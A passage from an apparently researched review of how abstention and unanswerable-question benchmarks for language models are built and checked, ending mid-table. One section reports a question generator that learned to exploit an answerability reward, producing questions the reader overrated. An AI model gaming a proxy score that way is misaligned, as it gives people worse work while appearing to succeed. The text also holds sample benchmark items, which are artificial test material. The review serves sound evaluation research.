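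Agreement can also come from memory. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a method that collects three answers to a question and measures their overlap. When the prompt didn't restrict the model to the supplied passages, it could give the same confident answer three times even though the passages were insufficient, with an agreement score of about 0.976. With the restriction, the model sometimes replied three times that it couldn't determine the answer, which also counts as near-perfect agreement. A round-trip program has the same problem if it only compares strings. Goel and colleagues told Gemini to reply "Answer not found in documents" when appropriate, and two such replies have an F1 of 1. The program has to treat a match between these replies as a failed check.

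Filtering also inflates the checker's score on the answerable questions, and probably the scores of closely related models, because only items the checker answered correctly remain. It makes sense to use a checker that isn't among the models under test.

### Scores from start and end positions

Another approach is to measure how confident a model is that the source contains an answer. An extractive reader, a model that answers by selecting a span, gives each token i a probability P_s(i) that the answer starts there and each token j a probability P_e(j) that it ends there. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, combined them into an answerability score:

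A = max over i ≤ j, j − i ≤ l of √(P_s(i) × P_e(j))

Here l is the greatest allowed distance between the first and last tokens of an answer. The score is the geometric mean of the two probabilities for the best span, so it is high only if the reader assigns a high probability to both ends. The table shows scores for the trial note, using invented probabilities. In each row the best span is "212", treated here as a single token, so i and j are the same.

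| Question and reader | P_s | P_e | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many patients were enrolled?" | 0.90 | 0.80 | √0.72 = 0.85 |
| "How many patients withdrew?", reader with a "no answer" option | 0.10 | 0.08 | √0.008 = 0.09 |
| "How many patients withdrew?", reader without that option | 0.85 | 0.75 | √0.6375 = 0.80 |

The last row shows the main weakness. The start probabilities over all tokens add up to 1, and so do the end probabilities. A reader model without a "no answer" option has to assign all of this probability to tokens in the text, and "212" is the only number of patients there. The score then measures how much better one span fits than the others, even if none of them answers the question.

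*End-to-End QA on COVID-19* (2020) used a score like this to filter generated questions about scientific papers. The researchers trained the reader on SQuAD 2.0 and then on another dataset, took its highest span score for each question, and discarded questions that scored below a threshold tuned on separate data. Because the filter uses the highest score anywhere in the passage, a question can pass even if its stored span is wrong. Checking that the best span matches the stored offsets would catch such cases.

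Xie and colleagues went further and trained a question generator to raise the score. The reward was

R = −log(1 − A + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.85 earns about 1.9 and a score of 0.09 earns about 0.09. Human raters then judged the questions that several versions of the generator wrote for 200 documents. The share they considered answerable fell from 67% for the original generator to 46% for the one trained on this reward.

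The reader was trained on HotpotQA, where many questions ask for a date, and it was confident about "what year" questions. The generator learned to write them, and their share rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. A version also trained on rewards for fluency and relevance still earned high answerability scores for bad questions, including one about "Terry's Store" when the source mentioned only Weber's Store. The reader also gave low scores to valid questions that required a comparison or general knowledge.

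Training a generator against a score exposes the score's flaws much more than filtering with it does, because the generator learns to produce whatever the reader overrates. I expect a filter to do less damage but still favour dates over comparisons. Xie and colleagues expected the score to become more useful as readers improved, which seems plausible. However, current chat models generate text and have no P_s or P_e, so a tester who wants this score has to run a separate extractive reader.

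### Relevance scores in AURA-QG

Rajshekar K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *AURA-QG*, score whole sets of generated questions without a language model to judge them and without reference answers. Their program splits a document into sentences, lists and overlapping groups of sentences. For each question it retrieves the most similar pieces by embedding, and a second, slower model reads the question together with each piece and gives a relevance score. A question counts as answerable if its best piece scores above 2.5:

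answerability = questions with a best score above 2.5 / all questions

Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the questions from four kinds of document. The ranges below cover two prompts and inputs from a single paragraph to a full document.

| Document | Questions counted as answerable |
|---|---|
| Car manuals | 86.5–95.8% |
| Economic surveys | 86.0–93.8% |
| Health brochures | 60.9–83.4% |
| Fiction | 40.8–63.3% |

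With one prompt, the model wrote questions directly, while with the other it extracted answer spans first and then wrote a question for each. The span-first prompt scored higher on answerability in 14 of 16 comparisons. This fits the evidence in the previous section for choosing the span first.

To validate the scores, the researchers showed people two sets of questions for each of 24 passages and asked which set was better. The answerability score favoured the set that people preferred in 17 cases. Coin tosses would do that well only about 3% of the time, so the score carries some information. But people judged the sets on several criteria, and the experiment doesn't show how often the program is right about an individual question. The researchers chose the 2.5 threshold to balance answerability, coverage of the document and repetition, and didn't calibrate it on questions that people had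 labelled as answerable or not.

A more basic problem for tests of abstention is that a relevance score can't be expected to separate an answerable question from a close unanswerable one. Good refusal-bait questions are relevant by design. For example, "How many patients withdrew?" is highly relevant to a sentence about how many patients enrolled, though that sentence doesn't answer it. The score can still remove questions unrelated to the document. The low scores for fiction may reflect the opposite error, where the scorer misses answers that are present, since answers in stories are often implicit or spread over a dialogue.

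### A removal test

If a span really supports an answer, removing it should make a difference. A tester can put the same question to a model under four conditions:

1. The model receives the full source.
2. It receives only the span.
3. It receives the source with the span deleted.
4. It receives no source.

The span here has to be the supporting sentence or quotation. Given only "212", a model could answer almost any question that calls for a number. In the first three conditions, the model is instructed to use only the supplied text and to say if the answer isn't there. In the fourth, it is instructed to answer from memory, so the question must name the trial.

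Published work uses each of these conditions separately. The first is round-trip checking. *ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark in which people marked the snippets that support each answer. Its metrics compare a model's output on the full text with its output on the snippets alone and on the text without them. CiteVQA hides one piece of evidence at a time, and many papers report accuracy without a source as a baseline. Running all four conditions on each generated item and interpreting the results together, as in the table below, combines these methods but is not an established procedure. In the table, "Yes" means that the model gives the stored answer.

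| Full source | Span only | Span deleted | No source | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The answer comes from the span and nowhere else | Keep the item if the span truly supports it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model knows the answer but follows the instruction to use the source | Keep it for open-book tests |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The source also gives the answer elsewhere | Store the other span as an alternative |
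| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model may be answering from memory or guessing from the question | Change the fact in a copy of the source and ask again |
| Yes | No | No | No | The span is necessary but not sufficient | Widen it or add another span |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The stored span is probably the wrong one | Find the right span or drop the item |
| No | Yes | No | No | Another passage contradicts the span, or the model got lost in a long source | Have a person read the source |
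| No | No | No | No | The label is wrong or the question is too hard for the model | Have a person answer it |

Suppose a longer version of the trial note also contains the sentence "Half of the patients, 106, received the drug." If the tester deletes the enrolment sentence, a model can still work out that 212 patients took part. A text search for "212" would find nothing, but the removal test would show a "Yes" in the third column.

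When the model answers correctly under all four conditions, the result doesn't show whether it used the source. The tester can then change the 212 to 348 everywhere in a copy of the source, change the 106 to 174 so that it is still half, and ask again. The model replies "348" if it reads the source and "212" if it relies on memory.

One reply per condition isn't enough, because a single attempt without a source can easily miss an answer the model is able to produce. Goel and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model answer questions from several datasets without any documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, 9.1% of its individual answers were right, but at least one of eight attempts was right for 37.8% of the questions, though some of those successes were presumably lucky guesses. Five attempts under each condition make 20 replies per item, which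 is feasible for a test of a few thousand questions.

The removal test shows where a model gets its answer, but not whether the answer is right. In the earlier example, "How many patients completed the trial?", a model that confuses enrolling with completing answers "212" from the full source and from the sentence alone, and abstains without the sentence. These results match the ideal pattern in the first row of the table, but the item is still wrong because 212 is the number of patients who enrolled. A stronger model or a person has to compare what the question asks with what the sentence states.

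### What people find when they check

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, test a pipeline that splits documents into sections or blocks, has a language model list the topics in each, and generates a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to write questions from six textbooks and then read 120 of the questions. In 111 cases (92.5%) the question was well formed and the answer was correct, but the textbook excerpt fully supported only 104 (86.7%). At least seven items therefore had a correct answer without full support.

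Many of the 16 unsupported items contained a true detail that the model had added from its own knowledge. In one, the textbook says that chromium in stainless steel forms a protective "oxide layer", and the generated answer calls it "chromium oxide". The reviewers marked this as wrong and unsupported, although the film on stainless steel is largely chromium oxide. Other questions used phrases such as "based on the descriptions provided" and made no sense without the document. This is a serious fault in the closed-book test the researchers were building, but it is harmless in an open-book test.

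Looking only at how a test ranks models can miss such errors. The ranking on these textbook questions had a correlation of 0.83 (1 means the same order) with the ranking on the human-written questions they were meant to imitate. The correlation was 0.91 for questions that a group of models had generated from 12 other datasets. But a test of abstention depends on individual labels. If 13% of its "answerable" questions lack support, a model that reads perfectly and abstains whenever it should would appear to abstain unnecessarily on those questions. Majurski and Matuszek suggest adding a second model that looks for faults in each item as the pipeline generates it.

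Human review is also limited, because people often disagree about whether a text answers a question. In *Conversations with Documents*, ter Hoeve, Sim and colleagues (2020) studied questions that people might ask a voice assistant about a work document. Crowdworkers read only the introduction to a document of about 3 to 10 pages and wrote questions about the rest. Three workers then read the full document and either marked an answer or reported that there was none. About 40% of their judgements were "no answer".

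All three workers agreed on whether the document contained an answer for 52.09% of the questions, and they split two to one on the rest. If each had tossed a coin, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. ter Hoeve and colleagues' conclusion that the workers agreed well seems generous. Given how often the workers chose "no answer", Fleiss' kappa works out to roughly 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

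Some of the disagreement probably comes from this particular task. In a document of several pages, one worker may find a passage that another missed. Many of the questions also took the form "Does the document state who is teaching the course?" If the document doesn't, one worker can reasonably answer "no" while another reports that there is no answer. I expect much better agreement on short questions about a single paragraph, though audits of finished datasets show that people make mistakes there too.

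A majority vote gives every question a label, but for nearly half of the questions in this study, changing one vote would have reversed the label. For a test, it is better to show a fourth reader the spans that the first three marked, which settles the cases where someone overlooked a passage. Discarding all remaining disputes would make the labels cleaner but would also remove borderline questions, which users do ask. If testers keep the votes with each question, they can report results with and without the disputed questions.

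## How are questions without a supported answer made?

A person can check an answerable question by reading its span and confirming that it answers the question. A refusal-bait question has no such span, so the person has to read the whole source to confirm that nothing in it answers the question.

Let d be the source, q the question and E any selection of passages from d. The two labels then make these claims:

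answerable: some E in d is enough to answer q

unanswerable: no E in d is enough to answer q

One example is enough to prove the first claim, but proving the second requires ruling out every selection of sentences. An answer may combine facts from different places, so ten sentences allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 selections. Readers don't check these one at a time, but they do have to notice any combination that supports an answer, such as the "half of the patients, 106" in the longer trial note in the previous section.

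Confirming that a question has no answer is harder in a closed-book test, because the evidence may be anything ever published. Test builders therefore choose a method of writing questions that gives them reason to expect no answer, then check as much as they can. The methods differ mainly in how good that reason is.

### Rewriting an answerable question

For SQuAD 2.0, each crowdworker received a Wikipedia article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. The interface showed the paragraph's existing answerable questions as inspiration, and the instructions suggested spending seven minutes on each paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the questions of any worker who wrote 25 or fewer for an article, since workers who misunderstood the task tended to quit early.

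They then sorted 100 of the finished questions by type. The table gives an example of each type, based on the trial note, "The trial enrolled 212 patients in Oslo between 2019 and 2021."

| Type of question | Number out of 100 | Version for the trial note | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name, number or date | 21 | How many patients did the trial enrol in Bergen? | 212 |
| An opposite | 20 | How many patients did the trial turn away? | 212 |
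| Something incompatible with what the text describes | 15 | How many healthy volunteers did the trial enrol? | 212 |
| An added or removed negation | 9 | In which city did the trial not enrol anyone? | Oslo |
| A condition that nothing in the text meets | 4 | In which single year did all the patients enrol? | 2019 |
| Anything else the text leaves open | 24 | How many patients withdrew? | 212 |
| Answerable by mistake | 7 | How many patients did the trial enrol in Norway? | 212, which most readers would accept |

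A small change to a question can leave it without a supported answer in the text, yet it still looks answerable because most of its words are the same. The method fails when the change is too small. For example, replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen" can make a question unanswerable, but if the replacement is "Norway", the text may still answer it because Oslo is in Norway.

The "unanswerable" label also applies only to the paragraph the question was written for. Each worker had to check only a few sentences for an answer, which is feasible in seven minutes, but the next paragraph of the same article may well contain one. A tester who gives a model the full article has to check the labels again before reusing them.

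Programs can make similar changes more cheaply. One that Rajpurkar and colleagues used for comparison replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with opposites from a dictionary. Its questions are much less varied than the crowdworkers'. Another program pairs the original question with a different paragraph from the same article that shares some of its words. That paragraph may still give the answer in other words, but more often it is so far off topic that nothing in it looks like an answer. Levy and colleagues also generated unanswerable examples automatically for a 2017 dataset, and 65% of those examples had no plausible wrong answer in the text.

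### Deleting the needed context

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of problems from three existing benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), and three mathematics subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. They selected problems with some context before the final question and paired each one with a copy in which they deleted everything before the question.

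Suppose a problem reads, "A trial enrolled 212 patients, and 17 withdrew. How many patients completed it?" The answer is 195. Deleting the first sentence leaves only "How many patients completed it?", and no number can be justified. So little text remains that a reader can easily confirm the question has no supported answer.

The method assumes that a question can't be answered without the deleted context. That is false for a problem such as "A statistician is planning a trial in Oslo. What is 25% of 212?", because the second sentence can be answered without the first. This is a real risk with mathematics exams, where many questions state the whole problem in their last sentence. The original problems are also public, so a model that has memorised one may be able to supply the missing numbers. Its answer would then be correct for the original problem even though the shortened copy doesn't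 support it.

Deleting all of the context also makes weak bait, because a question about "it" is obviously incomplete when nothing comes before it. A tester can instead delete only the fact that the question asks for. If the trial note then reads "The trial enrolled patients in Oslo, and 17 withdrew", the question "How many patients were enrolled?" still looks answerable, and "17" is a tempting reply. But this brings back the work of reading the remaining text, in case another sentence repeats or implies the fact. The removal test in the previous section can catch such sentences.

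### Asking just beyond a document

A user who hasn't read a document will often ask about something close to its topic that it doesn't cover. *ELOQ* imitates such questions with a procedure called guided hallucination, in which a model invents plausible facts and then asks about them. The sources are 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024, cut to roughly 300 words each. The procedure has six steps:

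1. A model extracts a list of factual claims from the article.
2. A program divides the claims into three groups by taking every third one.
3. The program replaces the claims in one group with the word "missing". The model sees the remaining list, but not the article, and fills the gaps. Its inventions replace the original claims, and the program moves on to the next group. It goes through all the groups several times, typically three.
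4. The model removes every claim that the article or the original list supports.
5. For each remaining claim, the model writes one short question about a key element of it.
6. The model rereads the article and removes any question that it answers.

Because the model doesn't see the article in step 3, it has to invent claims to fill the gaps. The surrounding claims keep the invented ones on topic. The model fills later gaps using a list that already contains invented claims, so the list drifts further from the article with each round.

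The list for the trial note might contain three claims: the trial enrolled 212 patients, it took place in Oslo, and it ran from 2019 to 2021. If the program hides the second claim, the model might write "The trial compared a new drug with a placebo". The note doesn't support this, so step 4 keeps it and it becomes the question "What did the trial compare the new drug with?" The model might also write "The trial took several years", which the note does support, so step 4 would remove it. Step 4 is necessary because, as *ELOQ* reports, such general claims remain even after several rounds.

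The same model writes the questions and decides whether the article answers them, so it can miss the same implication twice. The short articles help, since the model has only about 300 words to search. People labelled a sample of 216 questions, some answerable and some not, and the generated labels were right for 205 (94.9%). The 11 errors were split about equally between the two labels.

The recent articles were meant to stop models from answering from memory, but a question about a recent article can still concern older events. One published example is about how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020. The article never discusses that decision, but all the models tested had training data from after the draft and may know something about it. The question therefore needs the instruction to use only the article.

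According to Muhamed and colleagues, UAEval4RAG, another framework from 2024, generates several types of unanswerable question for any knowledge base, the collection of documents that a system can search. Labeling a question unanswerable then means claiming that the whole collection lacks an answer. *ELOQ*'s final filter wouldn't be enough to check this, because it reads a single article and another article may contain the answer.

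### Building in a false premise

A question can also assume something untrue about its source. For ResearchQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro is prompted to write adversarial questions that a careless reader would take for ordinary ones. The prompt suggests four patterns: asking about a placebo group in a single-group study, asking why the researchers used a statistical method they didn't use, asking about a population the study excluded, and asking about a measurement the paper didn't report.

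Imran and Solanky require each question to be stored with a sentence on what is wrong with it, so a reviewer can check that specific objection instead of searching for a flaw. Some items also store a quotation that directly refutes the premise.

Quoting a span that contradicts the question's assumption largely removes the problem of proving a negative. "Why did the trial stop enrolling patients in 2018?" assumes something that the words "between 2019 and 2021" contradict, so a reviewer can check the label by reading that span. No span contradicts "What did the placebo group receive?", because the trial note never mentions a placebo group. To confirm the same of a longer source, the reviewer would have to read all of it.

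A quotation chosen to refute a question's premise can still mislead. For example, a paper may describe a small study without a placebo group in one section and a larger, placebo-controlled study in another. A quotation about the small study would then seem to refute the premise that there was a placebo group, even though the larger study had one. Gemini has to read the paper correctly to avoid this error.

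### Inventing names and combinations

A common method for closed-book tests is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) describes a program that made up 62,411 names for nonexistent things, including 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places.

The program starts from lists of real names. It creates new words by joining parts of existing ones. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half of the words in a real term with words from the combined pool of real and new ones, so "nuclear chemistry" might become "entermolecule chemistry".

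Names of events and similar things need a different method because they usually combine a common pattern with something specific. The program collects word sequences that occur often within a category and joins them to rarer ones. For example, it joins "Battle for", which is common among historical events, to "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner".

Next, the program searches Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each name in four styles of capitalisation, and discards any name it finds. It puts the rest into question templates, some of which ask directly whether the thing exists, while others assume it does ("When was X first introduced?").

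Jung and Gonen count a name as non-existent if a search of Dolma finds no exact match, which they describe as a reasonable proxy. The search could still miss a real name that is too new, appears only in another language or is spelled differently in Dolma, but that seems unlikely for most of these odd combinations.

A more serious problem is that a phrase can make sense even if nobody has written it before. One published example is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a doctor could sensibly explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. PhantomBench counts any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, including that explanation. Invented single words, such as "Convulorrhea", are less prone to this problem, although a reader can still guess a meaning from their parts. Two human raters found the invented names about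 as plausible as rare real ones, which makes them good bait and possibly useful stand-ins for rare facts.

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented names as one of three ways to make questions that a model should decline. Its benchmark has 1,200 closed-book items, 240 of which have no supported answer. The examples in the table were made up for this comparison.

| Method | Items | Example | Why no answer should exist |
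|---|---|---|---|
| Put an invented name into an ordinary question | 96 | How many patients did the Brenhavik trial enrol? | No such trial is known |
| Combine familiar things in an unsupported way | 84 | Which Oslo hospital stored blood samples for the Framingham Heart Study? | No known source connects the two |
| Leave out information that the answer depends on | 60 | A trial in Oslo enrolled patients for three years. How many enrolled? | Many numbers fit the description |

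The reason in the last row is the strongest, because a reader can tell from the question alone, without searching the literature, that several answers are possible. For example, the trial could have enrolled 50 patients or 500.

Unsupported combinations are the riskiest because the two things may in fact be connected. The Framingham Heart Study is a long-running American study of heart disease with many research partners, and one of them could have sent samples to Oslo. Pairing more familiar things makes the question more tempting, but also makes it more likely that somebody has connected them. An invented name carries less of this risk because it has no history to search through.

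Several reviewers assessed each of the 240 items and settled their disagreements together. Searches of public indexes for the distinctive names and relations found no evidence that established a unique answer to any item. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that some public or private source might still contain one. They also kept words such as "fictional", "made-up" and "unpublished" out of the questions, since these would reveal the label.

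### Reusing flawed submissions

Most bait questions are flawed on purpose, but some come from mistakes that mathematicians made while writing difficult problems. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new problems from mathematicians for *SOOHAK*, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. They rejected problems that turned out to be badly posed, but kept 99 of them as refusal questions. Some contain contradictions, while others omit an assumption or have more than one answer.

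A published problem from the same project, slightly altered, shows how such a flaw can arise. The original concerns a polynomial f that satisfies two conditions for every real x:

f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x

f(f(x)) = 25x + 30

The task is to find f(1). In the first condition, the highest power of x has the same coefficient in f(x + 1) as in f(x), but twice that coefficient in 2f(x). If the power were 2 or more, the term −5x couldn't account for the difference, so f must have the form ax + b. Comparing coefficients gives a = 2a − 5 and a + b = 2b, so a = b = 5. Then f(x) = 5x + 5, which satisfies the second condition, and f(1) = 10.

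If the writer had typed 35 instead of 30, no polynomial would satisfy both conditions, and the problem would have no answer. The first condition would still lead to f(x) = 5x + 5, but f(f(x)) would then be 25x + 30, which contradicts the second condition. A solver who stopped after the first condition would still reply "10".

In mathematics, a short proof can establish that a question has no answer, either by deriving a contradiction or by finding two different answers that both satisfy the conditions. A reviewer needs to read only the problem. Rejected submissions are also useful because their writers believed the problems were sound, so the flaws are realistic and probably harder to spot than planted ones.

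The supply is limited, however, and reviewers can be wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know a convention in the field may think a problem is underspecified when a specialist would answer it correctly. Some flaws are also easy to fix. Many mathematicians would notice the typing error above and answer the intended problem, which is helpful in ordinary conversation. To get credit here, the solver has to point out that the problem is faulty as written. Declining without engaging with the mathematics doesn't count.

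### RefusalBench's six kinds of defect

RefusalBench combines several of these methods in one system. It starts from questions that models can answer and introduces a single defect into the question, the source or the fit between them. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish six kinds of defect:

| Defect | Where the edit goes | Version for the trial note | Why no answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Question or source | Source: "Trial A replaced trial B after it had enrolled 212 patients." Question: "Which trial enrolled 212 patients?" | "It" could mean either trial |
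| Contradiction | Source | Added sentence: "The official register lists 221 patients for the same trial." | Two credible numbers conflict |
| Missing information | Source | "212 patients" becomes "an undisclosed number of patients" | The number is gone |
| False premise | Question | "Why did the trial stop enrolling patients in 2018?" | It was enrolling patients after 2018 |
| Wrong level of detail | Fit between the two | "How many patients enrolled in March 2020?" | The source gives only a total for the whole period |
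| Opinion or prediction | Fit between the two | "Was Oslo the best city for the trial?" | The facts given don't settle a judgement |

Each of the six kinds of defect has three levels of intensity, which makes 18 combinations. Each combination has about ten edit instructions, called levers, for a total of 176. For missing information, one lever is to replace a price with "an undisclosed amount", another is to remove the clause that contains the answer, and a third is to describe a court trial but leave out the verdict. Experts wrote the logical conditions for each lever. Three language models then supplied examples, which entered the catalogue only if all three models agreed, and a human expert checked the result.

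The levels describe how serious the defect is. The three versions below apply different contradiction levers to the trial note.

| Level | Source | Question | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The trial enrolled about 200 patients. The exact number was 212. | Did the trial enrol more than 150 patients? | Yes |
| Medium | The trial's report gives 212 patients, and the official register gives 221. | How many patients were enrolled? | Abstain |
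| High | The trial's report gives 212 patients, and the official register gives 21,200. | How many patients were enrolled? | Abstain |

At the low level, the two numbers differ but support the same answer, so a model should answer. If abstaining were correct for every source with a conflict, a model could get full marks by declining whenever two numbers differed, without working out whether the difference affected the question. The low-level items penalize unnecessary abstention for each kind of defect, just as answerable questions do for the test as a whole.

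The high level tests whether a model still abstains when the defect is extreme. Many of its levers involve logical impossibilities, such as a switch that is on and off at the same time. High-level items aren't necessarily harder than medium ones, because a conflict between 212 and 21,200 is easier to notice than one between 212 and 221.

The right reply to a question with a low-level false premise is debatable. One lever produces a question that wrongly calls a company a subsidiary of another firm and asks for the name of the company's chief executive, which the source gives. The expected reply is the name. Under ResearchQA's instructions, the same question could count as adversarial, and the right reply would be to correct the premise. A reply that gives the name and corrects the mistake would satisfy a sensible reader of either test, but the grading rule has to allow it.

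### Several generators and a unanimous vote

To apply the levers, Muhamed and colleagues first chose 100 questions that all their leading models had answered correctly, each with a single supporting passage. If a model then answers an edited version wrongly, the edit is a more likely cause than the question's difficulty. They also chose 100 questions from GaRAGe, a dataset in which the evidence is spread over several passages, and gave each question ten passages, of which up to five were relevant and the rest were distractors.

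DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro made the edits. For a given question, defect and level, each model chose a lever from a list and produced its own edited version. All four models then reviewed every version, including their own. They checked whether the edit followed its lever, reached the intended level and changed only the permitted part. For medium and high items, they also checked whether a careful reader would abstain for the intended reason. An item passed only if all four models approved it. After sampling, the two finished sets had 1,600 and 1,506 items.

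The vote is necessary because models judge their own edits poorly, some too leniently and others too strictly. On the ten-passage sources, Nova Pro approved 98.5% of its own edits, while the other models approved 55.5% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 70.4% of its own edits, while the others approved 96.7%. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was low even on the single-passage questions, with an average kappa of 0.19.

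Muhamed and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason to require unanimity, which is reasonable, since a single reviewer's preferences would otherwise decide what enters the test. But the four votes aren't four independent checks, because one reviewer made the edit and Nova Pro approved almost everything on the ten-passage sources. Unanimity also favours defects that all four models can detect, since an item was unlikely to get in if one of them missed its defect. The benchmark later tests these same four models, among others, so it may be easier for them than for the rest.

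The approval rates also show that an answer is harder to remove from a longer source. For missing information, reviewers approved 92.8% of edits to single passages but only 72.5% of edits to ten-passage sources, where a generator can easily delete a fact from one passage and leave it in another. Ambiguity is similarly hard to introduce, because one clear passage can resolve the ambiguity in another. The ten-passage instructions therefore tell generators to put the ambiguity into several relevant passages or into the question itself.

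A human expert approved about nine in ten of the sampled items, but some of the published examples in the lever catalogue are doubtful. One pairs the source "The old man the boats" with the question "Who manned the boats?" The catalogue lists declining as the correct response because the sentence is ambiguous. Most readers do stumble over it, since they take "the old man" as a phrase, but it has only one grammatical reading, in which "man" is the verb and the answer is "the old". Another example pairs "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away" with "What did the dog do?" The sentence is hard to follow, but it means that the rat bit the cat, the cat chased the dog, and the dog ran away. In both cases the edit made the source confusing without removing the answer, so a model that read carefully and answered correctly would lose a mark.

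## Why does a question with no answer reveal over-confident answering?

Making sure that a question has no supported answer takes a lot of work, but it makes the model's replies much easier to interpret. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The stated evidence supports no definite answer to the question.
2. The model gives a definite answer.
3. Therefore the evidence doesn't support the model's answer.

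A refusal-bait question has no supported answer, so the tester can count any answer as over-confident without estimating what the model knows. The false-answer rate is the number of such answers divided by the number of refusal-bait questions. Jung and Gonen make the same point about the invented names in PhantomBench, where any information about the named thing is "hallucination by definition". "Over-confident" here means that the reply claims more than the evidence allows, not that the model feels certain.

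Either premise can fail. The first fails when a question labelled unanswerable has an answer, as 7% of sampled "unanswerable" SQuAD 2.0 questions did. Whether the second holds depends on what counts as a definite answer. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested an AI system called Jev on 100 multiple-choice questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev admitted ignorance on only 10, chose one of the substantive answers on 52, and chose "None of the above" on the other 38. The false-answer rate is 52% if "None of the above" counts as rejecting the question, and 90% if it counts as an answer.

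Abstaining also doesn't rule out over-confidence, since a model can abstain and still say something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models abstained on invented names and found false or invented claims in 11 of them. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model correctly said it knew of no such event, then described another invented incident, from 2017.

### Why hard answerable questions are harder to interpret

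If a model correctly replies "2019" when asked in which year a real trial began, it may have known the year or guessed it. Suppose a test consists of real questions like this. Let k be the share of questions whose answer the model knows, a the share of the remaining questions that it answers anyway, and g the share of those guesses that are right. If the model always answers correctly when it knows the answer, then:

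correct = k + (1 − k) × a × g

wrong = (1 − k) × a × (1 − g)

abstained = (1 − k) × (1 − a)

The tester wants to estimate *a*, the model's tendency to answer without knowing. But the three results add up to 1, so they provide only two independent equations for three unknowns. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, answers 25% incorrectly, and abstains on 25%. The table shows three explanations that fit these results equally well.

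| Share of guesses that are right (g) | Share of answers known (k) | Tendency to answer without knowing (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 42% | 57% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% |

Refusal-bait questions are designed so that k and g are both zero. The second equation then reduces to wrong = a, so the false-answer rate measures this tendency directly.

Models also sometimes get a question wrong even though they have the answer stored. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly and asked them again in prompts with the same meaning but a different setting. The models got some of these wrong, occasionally with high certainty. To check that the models had the facts stored, the researchers adjusted their internal activity in a way that should help only if they did. This removed up to 22% of the errors on known facts and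 less than 8% of the errors on unknown ones. A wrong answer to a question that has an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model was guessing.

### The objection that bait only tests for odd questions

The calculation gives the value of a for refusal-bait questions, but a model may behave differently on real questions it can't answer. It could learn to decline questions that look odd, such as ones with strange names or missing quantities, and still guess at ordinary facts it never learned. Its false-answer rate on refusal-bait questions would then be low even though it was poor at identifying which real questions it can't answer.

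In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell two kinds of uncertainty apart. A question has "data uncertainty" when it has no unique, objective answer because it is ambiguous or leaves something out, and "model uncertainty" when an answer exists but the model can't find it without help. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. A model has to reason about each question and then either answer it or choose one of the two labels.

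The answerable questions are deliberately hard. Many of the factual ones normally require a web search or a set of documents, but the models receive only the question, and the mathematics problems are olympiad-level. The unanswerable questions include school mathematics problems with a missing premise and philosophical or speculative questions from the SelfAware dataset. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that SelfAware's creators collected 2,858 candidates from question-and-answer websites and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators considered unanswerable.

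No annotator can say in advance which questions a model will fail, so Ren and colleagues count the answerable questions that each model actually gets wrong or declines. Their F1 score for each label simplifies to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

For data uncertainty, r is the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly labels "data uncertain", and f is the share of answerable questions it failed that it also labels "data uncertain". For model uncertainty, r is the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels correctly, and f is the share of unanswerable questions that it gives that same label. The last row of the table shows the score a model would get by calling every question "data uncertain".

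| F1 (%) | Factual: data uncertainty | Factual: model uncertainty | Mathematical: data uncertainty | Mathematical: model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
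| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Always "data uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

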